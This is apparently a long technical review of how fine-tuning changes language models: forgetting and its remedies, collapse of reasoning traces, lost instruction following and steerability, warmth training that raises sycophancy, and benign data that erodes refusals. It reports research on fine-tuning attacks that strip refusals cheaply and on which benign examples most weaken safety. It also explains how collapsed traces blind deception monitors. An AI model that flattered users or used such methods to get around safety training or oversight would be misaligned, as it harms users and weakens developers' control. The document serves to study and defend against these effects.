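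Suppose a model had only two weights, with gradients g_new = (3, −1) for the new task and g_old = (0, 2) for the older one. Their dot product is −2, so an ordinary step would worsen performance on the older task. The corrected gradient, (3, 0), still improves the new task and leaves performance on the older one unchanged. This protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only what the stored examples represent.

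Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need stored examples during the new training. It adds a charge for moving each weight away from its starting value:

loss = L_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,start)²

Here θᵢ is a weight and Fᵢ estimates how much the older task depends on it. Moving a weight with an F of 100 adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving one with an F of 1 by the same distance. Other methods constrain the model's outputs instead of its weights. Dark experience replay stores old prompts with the starting model's raw scores for each possible token, and penalises differences between those scores and the fine-tuned model's.

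A model that scores lower on a test after fine-tuning may still have the ability being tested. Shi and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, which found that forgetting often reflects a change in how the model responds. In such cases the "forgotten" ability resembles the password-locked ones, and a little training may bring it back.

### Which methods forget least

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and reach the conclusion stated in the title. The two effects are probably connected, since a method that changes the model less will tend to learn less and forget less.

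Comparisons of forgetting between fine-tuning methods have to account for how much the models learned. Shi and colleagues taught new facts to three small models in two subject areas. Full supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers about those facts by 15.2 percentage points on average and lowered scores on general benchmarks by 28.1. LoRA gained 5.1 points and lost 13.7. LoRA caused about half as much forgetting but taught only about a third as much, so it lost more per point gained (2.7 against 1.8). Other LoRA settings might have done better.

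Training on the model's own outputs is another way to limit the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on outside answers. The form of the updates suggests why. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token from an outside answer with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. The model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it already gave a high probability, so learning from them usually requires smaller changes.

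Reinforcement fine-tuning and on-policy self-distillation both train a model on its own answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a KL penalty can also keep the model closer to its starting point. In self-distillation, a version of the model acts as its own teacher. In tests by Shi and colleagues, self-distillation gained 8.5 points and lost 14.2, a slightly better ratio than full supervised fine-tuning. They did not test reinforcement fine-tuning, so their results can't be used to compare it with LoRA.

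Reinforcement fine-tuning tends to make a model lose its rarer solutions, which ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, first-attempt accuracy rose while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. A company that takes one answer per question may never notice, but one that generates many candidates and picks the best could get worse results.

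### Reasoning traces that disappear

Many recent models write out their reasoning between markers before giving the final answer, so that software can separate the two. Downstream developers often fine-tune these models on questions and answers that contain no reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested how this fine-tuning affects the models' reasoning.

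Researchers trained four open-weight models with LoRA on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training answer had an explanation and a final result, but no separate reasoning trace. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics and programming. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and separable from the answer, whatever its quality. The table gives percentages before and after training, with each model's default format for answers without reasoning.

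| Model | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid traces | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 |

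Qwen3-8B had stopped producing valid reasoning traces for chemistry by step 700 of 2,000. Its default format puts an empty reasoning block before every training answer, so the loss directly rewards opening the block and immediately closing it. A developer who checked only chemistry accuracy would still consider three of these runs a success.

Part of Qwen's gain in chemistry also came from finishing more of its answers. Its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, but before training, 27% of its responses broke off during the reasoning. Among the responses with a valid reasoning trace, 39.6% were already correct. Its ability in chemistry therefore probably improved less than its overall accuracy did.

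In mathematics, Qwen was still right 98% of the time when it produced a valid trace. Its other responses either had an empty trace (21.7% of all responses) or broke off before the end (18.2%). If none of the unfinished responses counted as correct, the reported figures imply that about 93% of the responses with an empty trace were correct. Most of the lost accuracy would then come from responses that never reached an answer. Olmo's decline fits this explanation even better, since 55% of its responses broke off and 92% of the rest were correct.

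The effect isn't limited to one model size or subject. The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its chemistry traces, and Qwen3-8B lost traces when trained on mathematics or code instead, though each of these checks was run only once. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but the models also learned less chemistry.

A small change to the loss prevented much of the damage. The empty reasoning block stayed in the training text but was left out of the loss, so the model was not trained to reproduce it. Qwen then kept valid traces in 81% of its chemistry answers and nearly all its mathematics answers, though its chemistry accuracy reached only 43%. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5 mini to the training data worked better for Qwen, with 51% accuracy and 99% valid traces. The same data made Olmo worse, cutting its valid traces in mathematics to 22%, so a fix that works for one model needs to be tested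 on others.

Developers read reasoning traces to find out why a model made a mistake, and some run software that scans them for signs of deception or rule-breaking. If this software catches 80% of the problems that appear in a valid trace, and problems are equally likely with and without a trace, Qwen's change in mathematics would cut the share of all problems caught from 79% to 48%. In chemistry, the software would catch none. Unless it treats an empty trace as a fault, it would also raise fewer alarms, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model's behaviour.

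A model may still produce traces after the training, but that doesn't make them trustworthy. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check 200 of Qwen's valid mathematics traces, and it judged 94 of the 100 from before the training correct and 92 of the 100 from after. But even a correct trace may not be what produced the answer, and their experiments did not test whether it was.

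## How fine-tuning changes obedience to instructions

Fine-tuning a model to follow a format, tone or refusal policy more reliably can also make it less likely to follow instructions that ask for something else. A model trained on two-sentence replies to customers may write only two sentences when a customer asks for a letter of complaint.

### Setting a new default

In *PALMS* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI showed that a small dataset can change a model's default behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on fewer than a hundred questions and answers written to reflect chosen values, and human raters found the new answers closer to those values. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic text when asked to be toxic. Without either instruction, it was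 no less toxic than GPT-3. The training had made toxicity easier to steer in both directions but had barely changed the model's default.

Narrower training can almost completely determine which option a model chooses by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, using between 219 and 254 questions. They kept the rest for testing, including every question about work or family. With supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 all chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions before finishing one pass through the training data.

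The new default also appeared in written answers, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, Llama-3.1's average rose from 4.0 to 6.1.

An operator can try to set a refusal policy in the same way. A bank might want its assistant to explain what a bond is but decline to tell a customer whether to buy one. The training file then needs examples of both explanations and refusals. If it contained only refusals, the loss would reward the model for refusing any question about investments, and no example would correct that behavior.

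### When short training answers shorten everything

Shi and colleagues' experiments in teaching small models new facts show how badly an accidental default can damage instruction following. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about energy and engineering and, separately, on 9,600 pairs drawn from recent biomedical articles. The table gives averages over the six resulting models.

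| Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | −0.4 | none written | none written |

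In one IFEval task, the model must write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter without capitals. After training on the biomedical facts, it wrote a single eight-word sentence instead of a letter, and began it with a capital: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340, so the models had learned to answer briefly as well as learning the facts.

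Brevity alone doesn't account for the failures. The pass rate fell by only 11 points on instructions about length, but by 55 points or more on instructions that required a particular structure or content. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could not extract a result from 45% of answers, up from 6%. Some of those answers may have been right but in the wrong format, which would still be a problem for a company whose software has to read them.

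MMLU scores hardly changed because the scoring compared the probabilities that each model gave to the listed options, and the models didn't have to write anything. The stable score suggests that the models' knowledge was largely intact, but a company that checked its fine-tuned model only on MMLU would not have noticed that the model had stopped following instructions.

Shi and colleagues prevented most of the damage with a method they call InstructReplay. Before fine-tuning, each model answers 9,600 general prompts once, covering instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. The program saves these answers. During training, it matches every batch of new facts with an equal number of saved answers and minimises

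loss = L_facts + λ · L_replay

L_replay is the KL divergence between the starting model's token probabilities and the new model's, averaged over the saved answers. The team set λ to 0.25. This term penalizes drift in the model's ordinary answers while leaving it free to change on the new facts.

Replay cut the average drop on the five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models still gained 15.5 points on the new facts, compared with 15.2 without replay. IFEval scores fell by only 2.6 points, and SmolLM3 again wrote a proper letter in lowercase. Training on the biomedical facts took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model, so the method needs little compute at this scale.

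The team then applied the same penalty to other kinds of text. When it was applied to the answers about the new facts, IFEval still fell by 43.3 points, though this version covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the main method. When it was applied to text the model had generated without a prompt, IFEval fell by 14.2 points, with the same number of tokens as the main method. The penalty seems to protect behaviour mainly in the kind of text where it applies. The source of the saved answers also mattered. Training on ready-made answers from a public dataset led to an average drop of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 when the models trained in the same way on their own answers.

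These results come from short training runs on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The saved prompts were also similar in kind to those in the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues did not test long documents or refusals, so a company that relies on either would need to test them itself.

### Reasoning training and ignored instructions

Training a model to reason at length can also weaken instruction following. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in a prompt 50.7% of the time. Newer models may well do better, and because the models were trained differently, comparing their scores can't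 show what caused their failures.

Their training experiment is more informative because it compares models before and after training. The team trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or with both in turn. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentages, were as follows.

| Training | All instructions followed | Mathematics benchmarks |
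|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement only, with a format reward | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the number of prompts one model fully obeyed from 67 to 33 out of 420. Under most methods, the other three models lost only one to three percentage points, a handful of prompts, which could be due to chance. All four models followed few instructions before fine-tuning, so the loss might be larger or smaller for a model that initially follows most instructions.

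In the last row, training also included a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its instruction following and still improved at mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 1.2% to 11.2% in mathematics without becoming less obedient. It obeyed 11.0% of prompts, up from 10.0%, a difference of only four prompts.

Longer reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length. The version trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens obeyed 19.1% of prompts and averaged 28.7% in mathematics, while the version trained with about 8,000 tokens obeyed 14.3% and averaged 39.8% in mathematics. The researchers suggest that a long chain of reasoning separates the instruction from the final answer, so the model gives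 the instruction less weight.

One test of this idea repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed the instructions in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, so in many cases it could follow an instruction but needed it repeated. The repetition also lowered the share of correct solutions, from 70.0% to 63.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.9% to 30.0% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

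### Warmth and its effect on accuracy

Fine-tuning a model for a chosen trait can also change more than the operator intended. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a friendlier style. The rewriting instructions, included in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to reassure the user, use informal language and validate the user's feelings while keeping every fact unchanged.

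The warm models nevertheless made more factual mistakes. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

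Errors increased by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since the average on plain questions is lower. Even 7.4 points is large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks.

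Fine-tuning on the same conversations did not have this effect when the replies were rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. Three of the models were trained this way, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Shorter answers don't explain the warm models' increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest held their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. In most cases, those tests would not have revealed the problem.

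Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on human text learns the two habits together. The rewriting instructions may have added to the effect, since a model that learns to validate a user's feelings could easily start to validate the user's beliefs too.

The team found signs of the same trade-off when they only prompted models to be warm, so warmth itself seems to cause it, whether an operator trains for it or prompts for it. A trained tone is harder to switch off than a prompted one when a conversation turns to medicine, unless an instruction can override it.

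### Losing the opposite behaviour

Dierking and colleagues tested whether an instruction can override a trained default. Their prompts described one side of a value as the principle to follow and told the model to answer accordingly, even if it would recommend otherwise. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

Llama-3.1 passed this test on 88% of questions before fine-tuning. It passed on 27% after 48 steps of supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and on 0.9% after three passes through the data. The fine-tuned models chose the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. The pass rate fell just as severely on questions about work and family, which were not in the training data.

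A model could fail this test because it no longer recognises which answer fits the instruction, or because it recognises the answer but chooses the other one. To tell these apart, the researchers described one side and asked only which of the two answers expressed it. Llama-3.1's success fell from 76% to 11%, so in most of the failures the model also failed to recognise the requested side. In fewer cases, it identified the right answer but still didn't choose it when told to.

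The multiple-choice figures make the loss of obedience look worse than it would be in most real use, because operators usually want written answers. The team also removed the answer options and asked the fully trained models to take the side opposite to their training. The models averaged 5.1 on the seven-point scale, where 7 means full compliance and 4 means the model took neither side. The original model had averaged around 6.3, so the fine-tuned models still leaned the way the prompt asked, but less strongly. They followed instructions to take the trained side as well as the original model did.

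Training can give a model an extreme default even when the data contains disagreement. In one set of experiments, researchers trained reward models on preferences in which 75% of the labels favoured one side and 25% the other, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. With the weakest KL penalty, Llama-3.1 chose the majority side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). When the labels were split 55 to 45, it did so on 70%.

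The KL penalty formula shows why a modest preference can grow so much. If two answers differ in reward by Δ and the penalty has coefficient β, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(Δ/β). If the starting model is evenly split, Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the odds become about 55 to 1, so the model gives the favoured answer 98% of the time. The reward models trained on the 75/25 labels scored the majority's preferred answer higher on most questions, even those outside their training data, so the minority view had almost disappeared before reinforcement learning began. A company that pools ratings from customers with different tastes could likewise make one group's taste the default for everyone.

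These experiments are deliberately one-sided, while commercial training usually mixes many aims. The team also ran each configuration only once. After training, some models gave very little probability to either answer letter, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable. But six versions of Llama-3.1 still gave the two letters at least 80% of the probability, and their steerability was no higher than 0.9%, so the result doesn't depend on the models with less reliable scores.

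### Training that keeps both

A strong default doesn't always reduce steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the model defaulted to the trained side almost every time, at every training strength they tried. Steerability stayed above 80% with a β of 2, which holds the model close to its starting point, but fell below 25% with a β of 0.05. The weaker restraint barely improved the default and removed most of the steerability, so operators should stop strengthening the training once the default is reliable enough. Supervised fine-tuning may leave little room for this, given how much steerability Llama-3.1 had lost after 48 steps.

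In some reinforcement learning runs with written answers, the models trained under the weakest KL penalty had the strongest default and also followed steering instructions better than those trained under a heavier penalty (5.4 against 4.3 on the seven-point scale). This is evidence against a simple trade-off between control and consistency, but it is weak because about a third of the answers at both settings were unusable.

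Further training can also restore steerability. Dierking and colleagues took the Llama-3.1 models that had lost nearly all of it and trained them only to recognise which answer matched a described side. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, above its original level, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. But one model kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave usable written answers only 21% of the time. The recognition prompts also closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that wording.

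The researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. The starting model gave the liberal position on 82% of these questions and was steerable on only 46%. Training towards one group and then on recognition strengthened both the default and the steerability, with the models giving that group's position by default on 90% of questions and being steerable on 66%.

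Dierking and colleagues also cite two less encouraging studies of ordinary instruction training. Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their pre-trained versions across many tasks. Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that during instruction training, models rely first more and then less on information in the prompt that contradicts facts they have memorised. A test at the end of a training run may therefore miss a more controllable version from the middle.

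It is also possible to train for steerability itself. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on that lets an operator set how strongly a model should follow an instruction, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training uses the model's token probabilities with the instruction and without it, and combines them:

p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

At α = 1, the model behaves as it would with an ordinary prompt. Lower values weaken the instruction and higher values strengthen it. Suppose the instruction is to keep the answer short, and at some point in the answer the model has a 20% chance of stopping without the instruction and a 60% chance with it. If the only alternative is to continue, the chance of stopping is 38% at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 2.

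Computing this directly means running the model twice for every token. The add-on learns to imitate the result in a single run, and Gemma-2-9B ran at 96 to 99% of its original speed with it. In the reported tests, traits such as humour grew stronger as the setting rose, and combining the add-on with an ordinary prompt improved compliance with instructions that a program can check.

These successes all use training material that includes more than one behaviour. InstructGPT's examples covered many kinds of instruction, InstructReplay saves answers to thousands of different prompts, and recognition training covers both sides of each value. DIAL learns from the difference that an instruction makes. If every answer in a training file has the same length, tone or opinion, training can't reward the model for reading the instruction. An operator who wants short answers by default and long ones on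 request should therefore include examples of requests for long answers, paired with long answers.

Operators also need to test the finished model with their own system prompts. IFEval and the mathematics test by Fu and colleagues mostly measure whether a model follows a user's request, rather than whether it still follows the system prompt when a user asks for something the prompt forbids. Specialised models can also react badly to unfamiliar prompts, as the Verilog models did when Collini and colleagues changed the prompt format. A basic check is to run the same requests through the starting model and the fine-tuned one under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that asks for the trained behaviour and one that asks for its opposite. If the fine-tuned model does well under the first two but much worse than the starting model under the third, the training has strengthened the default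 behaviour and made the model less steerable.

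## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The drop in refusals ranges from almost none to most of the requests tested, depending on the model, the data, the training settings and how researchers score the answers.

### The 2023 experiment

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. They used three kinds of data:

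- **Openly harmful:** prohibited requests, each paired with an answer that complied.
- **Identity-shifting:** ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model plays an assistant that obeys every order.
- **Harmless:** the public instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of questions about images.

They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. This test set became HEx-PHI, which Zhang and colleagues later used. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the percentages below count only answers that scored 5.

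| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest rate reached) | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

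In the best-known result, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They reported the problem to OpenAI before publication, and the model is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how easy the same attack would be today.

The three harmless datasets matter more to a company with no bad intentions. The team trained the models for only one pass through each dataset and, for Llama 2, used the settings in Meta's official guidelines. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increases. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. More passes through the data did not always raise the rate further, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

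Fine-tuning also weakened refusals unevenly. Whichever harmless dataset was used, both models were more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful request. A company that tests its fine-tuned model on only a few kinds of harmful request could therefore miss most of the change.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

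Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) filtered harmful examples out of the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 of the remaining examples. The original model complied with none of 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random examples, it complied with 13.0%. After training on the 100 examples whose internal representations most resembled those of harmful data, it complied with 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% it complied with after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

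Many of the most damaging examples were lists or calculations. Training on 100 ordinary list examples led to a rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 mathematical examples led to 56.3%. Layout seems to matter as well as subject, because the random examples also did more damage when their answers were lists (55.5%). He et al. suggest that such answers start directly with content, so learning them may make the model less likely to open with an apology.

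They also tested GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. After training on 100 random problems, the model complied with 41.0% of harmful requests. After training on the 100 problems that least resembled harmful data, it complied with 19.4%, and its accuracy in mathematics was almost the same (19.2% against 21.0%). A developer may be able to avoid some of the damage by choosing examples carefully, with little loss of accuracy on the task.

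Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for statistical outliers in harmless datasets without using harmful data for comparison. They used the same 1-to-5 scale as Qi and colleagues but reported the average score. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 3.47 after training on 100 outliers and 3.55 after training on openly harmful examples. The team tested seven models and found that outliers identified with one model also weakened the refusals of others.

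Their first method mostly selected examples with very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model comply with many more harmful requests, but its replies were too short to be of much use. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one such model only named a drug. The team then adjusted the method to favour longer answers, and the resulting models gave more detailed harmful responses.

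Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the damage depends on whether training turns refusals into answers. Openly harmful data does this directly. Harmless data can do it too if it includes requests the starting model would have refused, and the model may then refuse less in general. They found that existing harmless datasets did comparatively modest damage. But a company might do more damage when correcting an overcautious model, for instance by training a hospital's assistant to answer ordinary dosage questions it used to refuse.

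Leaving out the examples most likely to weaken refusals doesn't make fine-tuning safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used He and colleagues' selection method to find the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to weaken refusals. After training on these examples, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random ones.

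### The effect of more training, LoRA and extra safety training

Zhang and colleagues measured how refusals change over a longer training run. They trained three models on school mathematics and, separately, on writing database queries. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Model | Training data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
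|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Database queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 |

Each model's rate rose at every step. Training on database queries raised it more than training on mathematics, but the database dataset was eight to ten times as large, so the difference may come from the amount of training as much as from the subject. Zhang and colleagues also found that task performance generally kept improving as refusals weakened, so a developer who watches only the task score would see no reason to stop training.

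Guo and colleagues saw refusals weaken much faster. When they updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in only 25 steps. But this training was harsh enough to cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 69% to 55%. With 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A company would probably notice that much damage and discard the model.

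LoRA did less harm at first. Llama's rate was only 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000. The model's MMLU score was still 65%, so it had kept most of its general knowledge, and a company could easily deploy such a model without noticing that it had lost many of its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was lower, at 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost a substantial share of their refusals after LoRA training on school mathematics. Customers of a service that uses LoRA, such as Microsoft's, therefore can't assume that LoRA protects refusals.

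Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave modest and inconsistent protection in experiments by Guo and colleagues. They trained copies of Llama and Qwen to refuse harmful requests, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and all the copies started with a harmful compliance rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's rate reached 59.6% with the larger safety set and 85.7% with the smaller one, compared with 75.4% without extra safety training. Qwen's reached 67.5% with the larger set, slightly above the 63.6% without it. When the team used Dolly instead of Alpaca, the larger set lowered the final rate by about two points for Llama and six for Qwen. The experiments covered only one kind of safety training, and a developer's full programme might do better.

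In their own tests of small models, Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can weaken refusals. The newest models in all these experiments are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025. Models released in 2026 may keep their refusals better or worse.

### How far to trust the numbers

Chance alone can change how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests by several percentage points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the compliance rate substantially for both models on both datasets. But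 in the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced rates of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

The result also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. The Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. If the compliance rate is five points lower in a single run with a new safeguard, the drop may be due to chance.

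Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training procedure causes the damage regardless of the data. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B wrote itself. Training on these did far less harm, so most of the damage seems to come from learning new answers. This fits the earlier finding that training a model on its own outputs tends to cause less forgetting.

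Rates from different papers are hard to compare. He et al. and Guo et al. both trained on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. He et al. reported a rate of 13.0% for Llama-2-7B, while Guo et al. reported 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models, test requests and judges all differed, so we can't tell from these two papers alone how much each contributed to the gap.

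Some of the measured loss may be only a change of style or a scoring error. The simplest scoring method checks only for stock refusal phrases, so it would count a curt "No" as compliance. He et al. scored their models with this method and with a stricter one, in which GPT-3.5 judged the content of each answer. After training on openly harmful examples, the compliance rate was 95.3% by phrase matching and 65.8% by GPT-3.5's judgement. After training on random Alpaca examples, the rates were 18.7% and 13.0%, respectively.

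Fraser and colleagues likewise found that some answers their judge had marked as compliant were essentially harmless. When asked for hate speech, the Mistral models wrote more toxic text after fine-tuning, while the average toxicity of the Llama models' answers changed much less. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that the choice of test or judge can change researchers' conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning.

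These errors can inflate the increase, but they probably don't explain all of it. In the test by He and colleagues, the rate rose from 0% to 13.0% even under the stricter scoring. Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers and used the same judge before and after training, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals is therefore strong, but the size of the loss in any one experiment is much less certain.

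### Why the opening words matter

One explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Guan and colleagues attribute this idea, known as shallow alignment, to a 2024 paper by Qi and others. A model that has begun its answer with "I'm sorry, but" will probably go on to refuse, and one that has begun with "1. The first step is" will probably go on to comply. If safety training mostly changed which opening is likely, fine-tuning that shifts the opening can undo it.

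A small example shows how little needs to change. Suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 when it gets a harmful request. The odds of refusal are 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. Now suppose that fine-tuning on direct answers lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 5. The new odds are

49 · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.33

which is a probability of about 0.25. The model may recognise the harmful request as well as before, but it now opens with a refusal only a quarter of the time.

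If the refusal had started with a probability of 0.9999, the same shift would have left it at about 0.985. But at temperature 0, both models refuse every time before fine-tuning, so a harmful compliance rate of 0% doesn't show how large a shift the refusals can withstand. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' extra safety training gave so little protection even though it brought the starting rate to zero.

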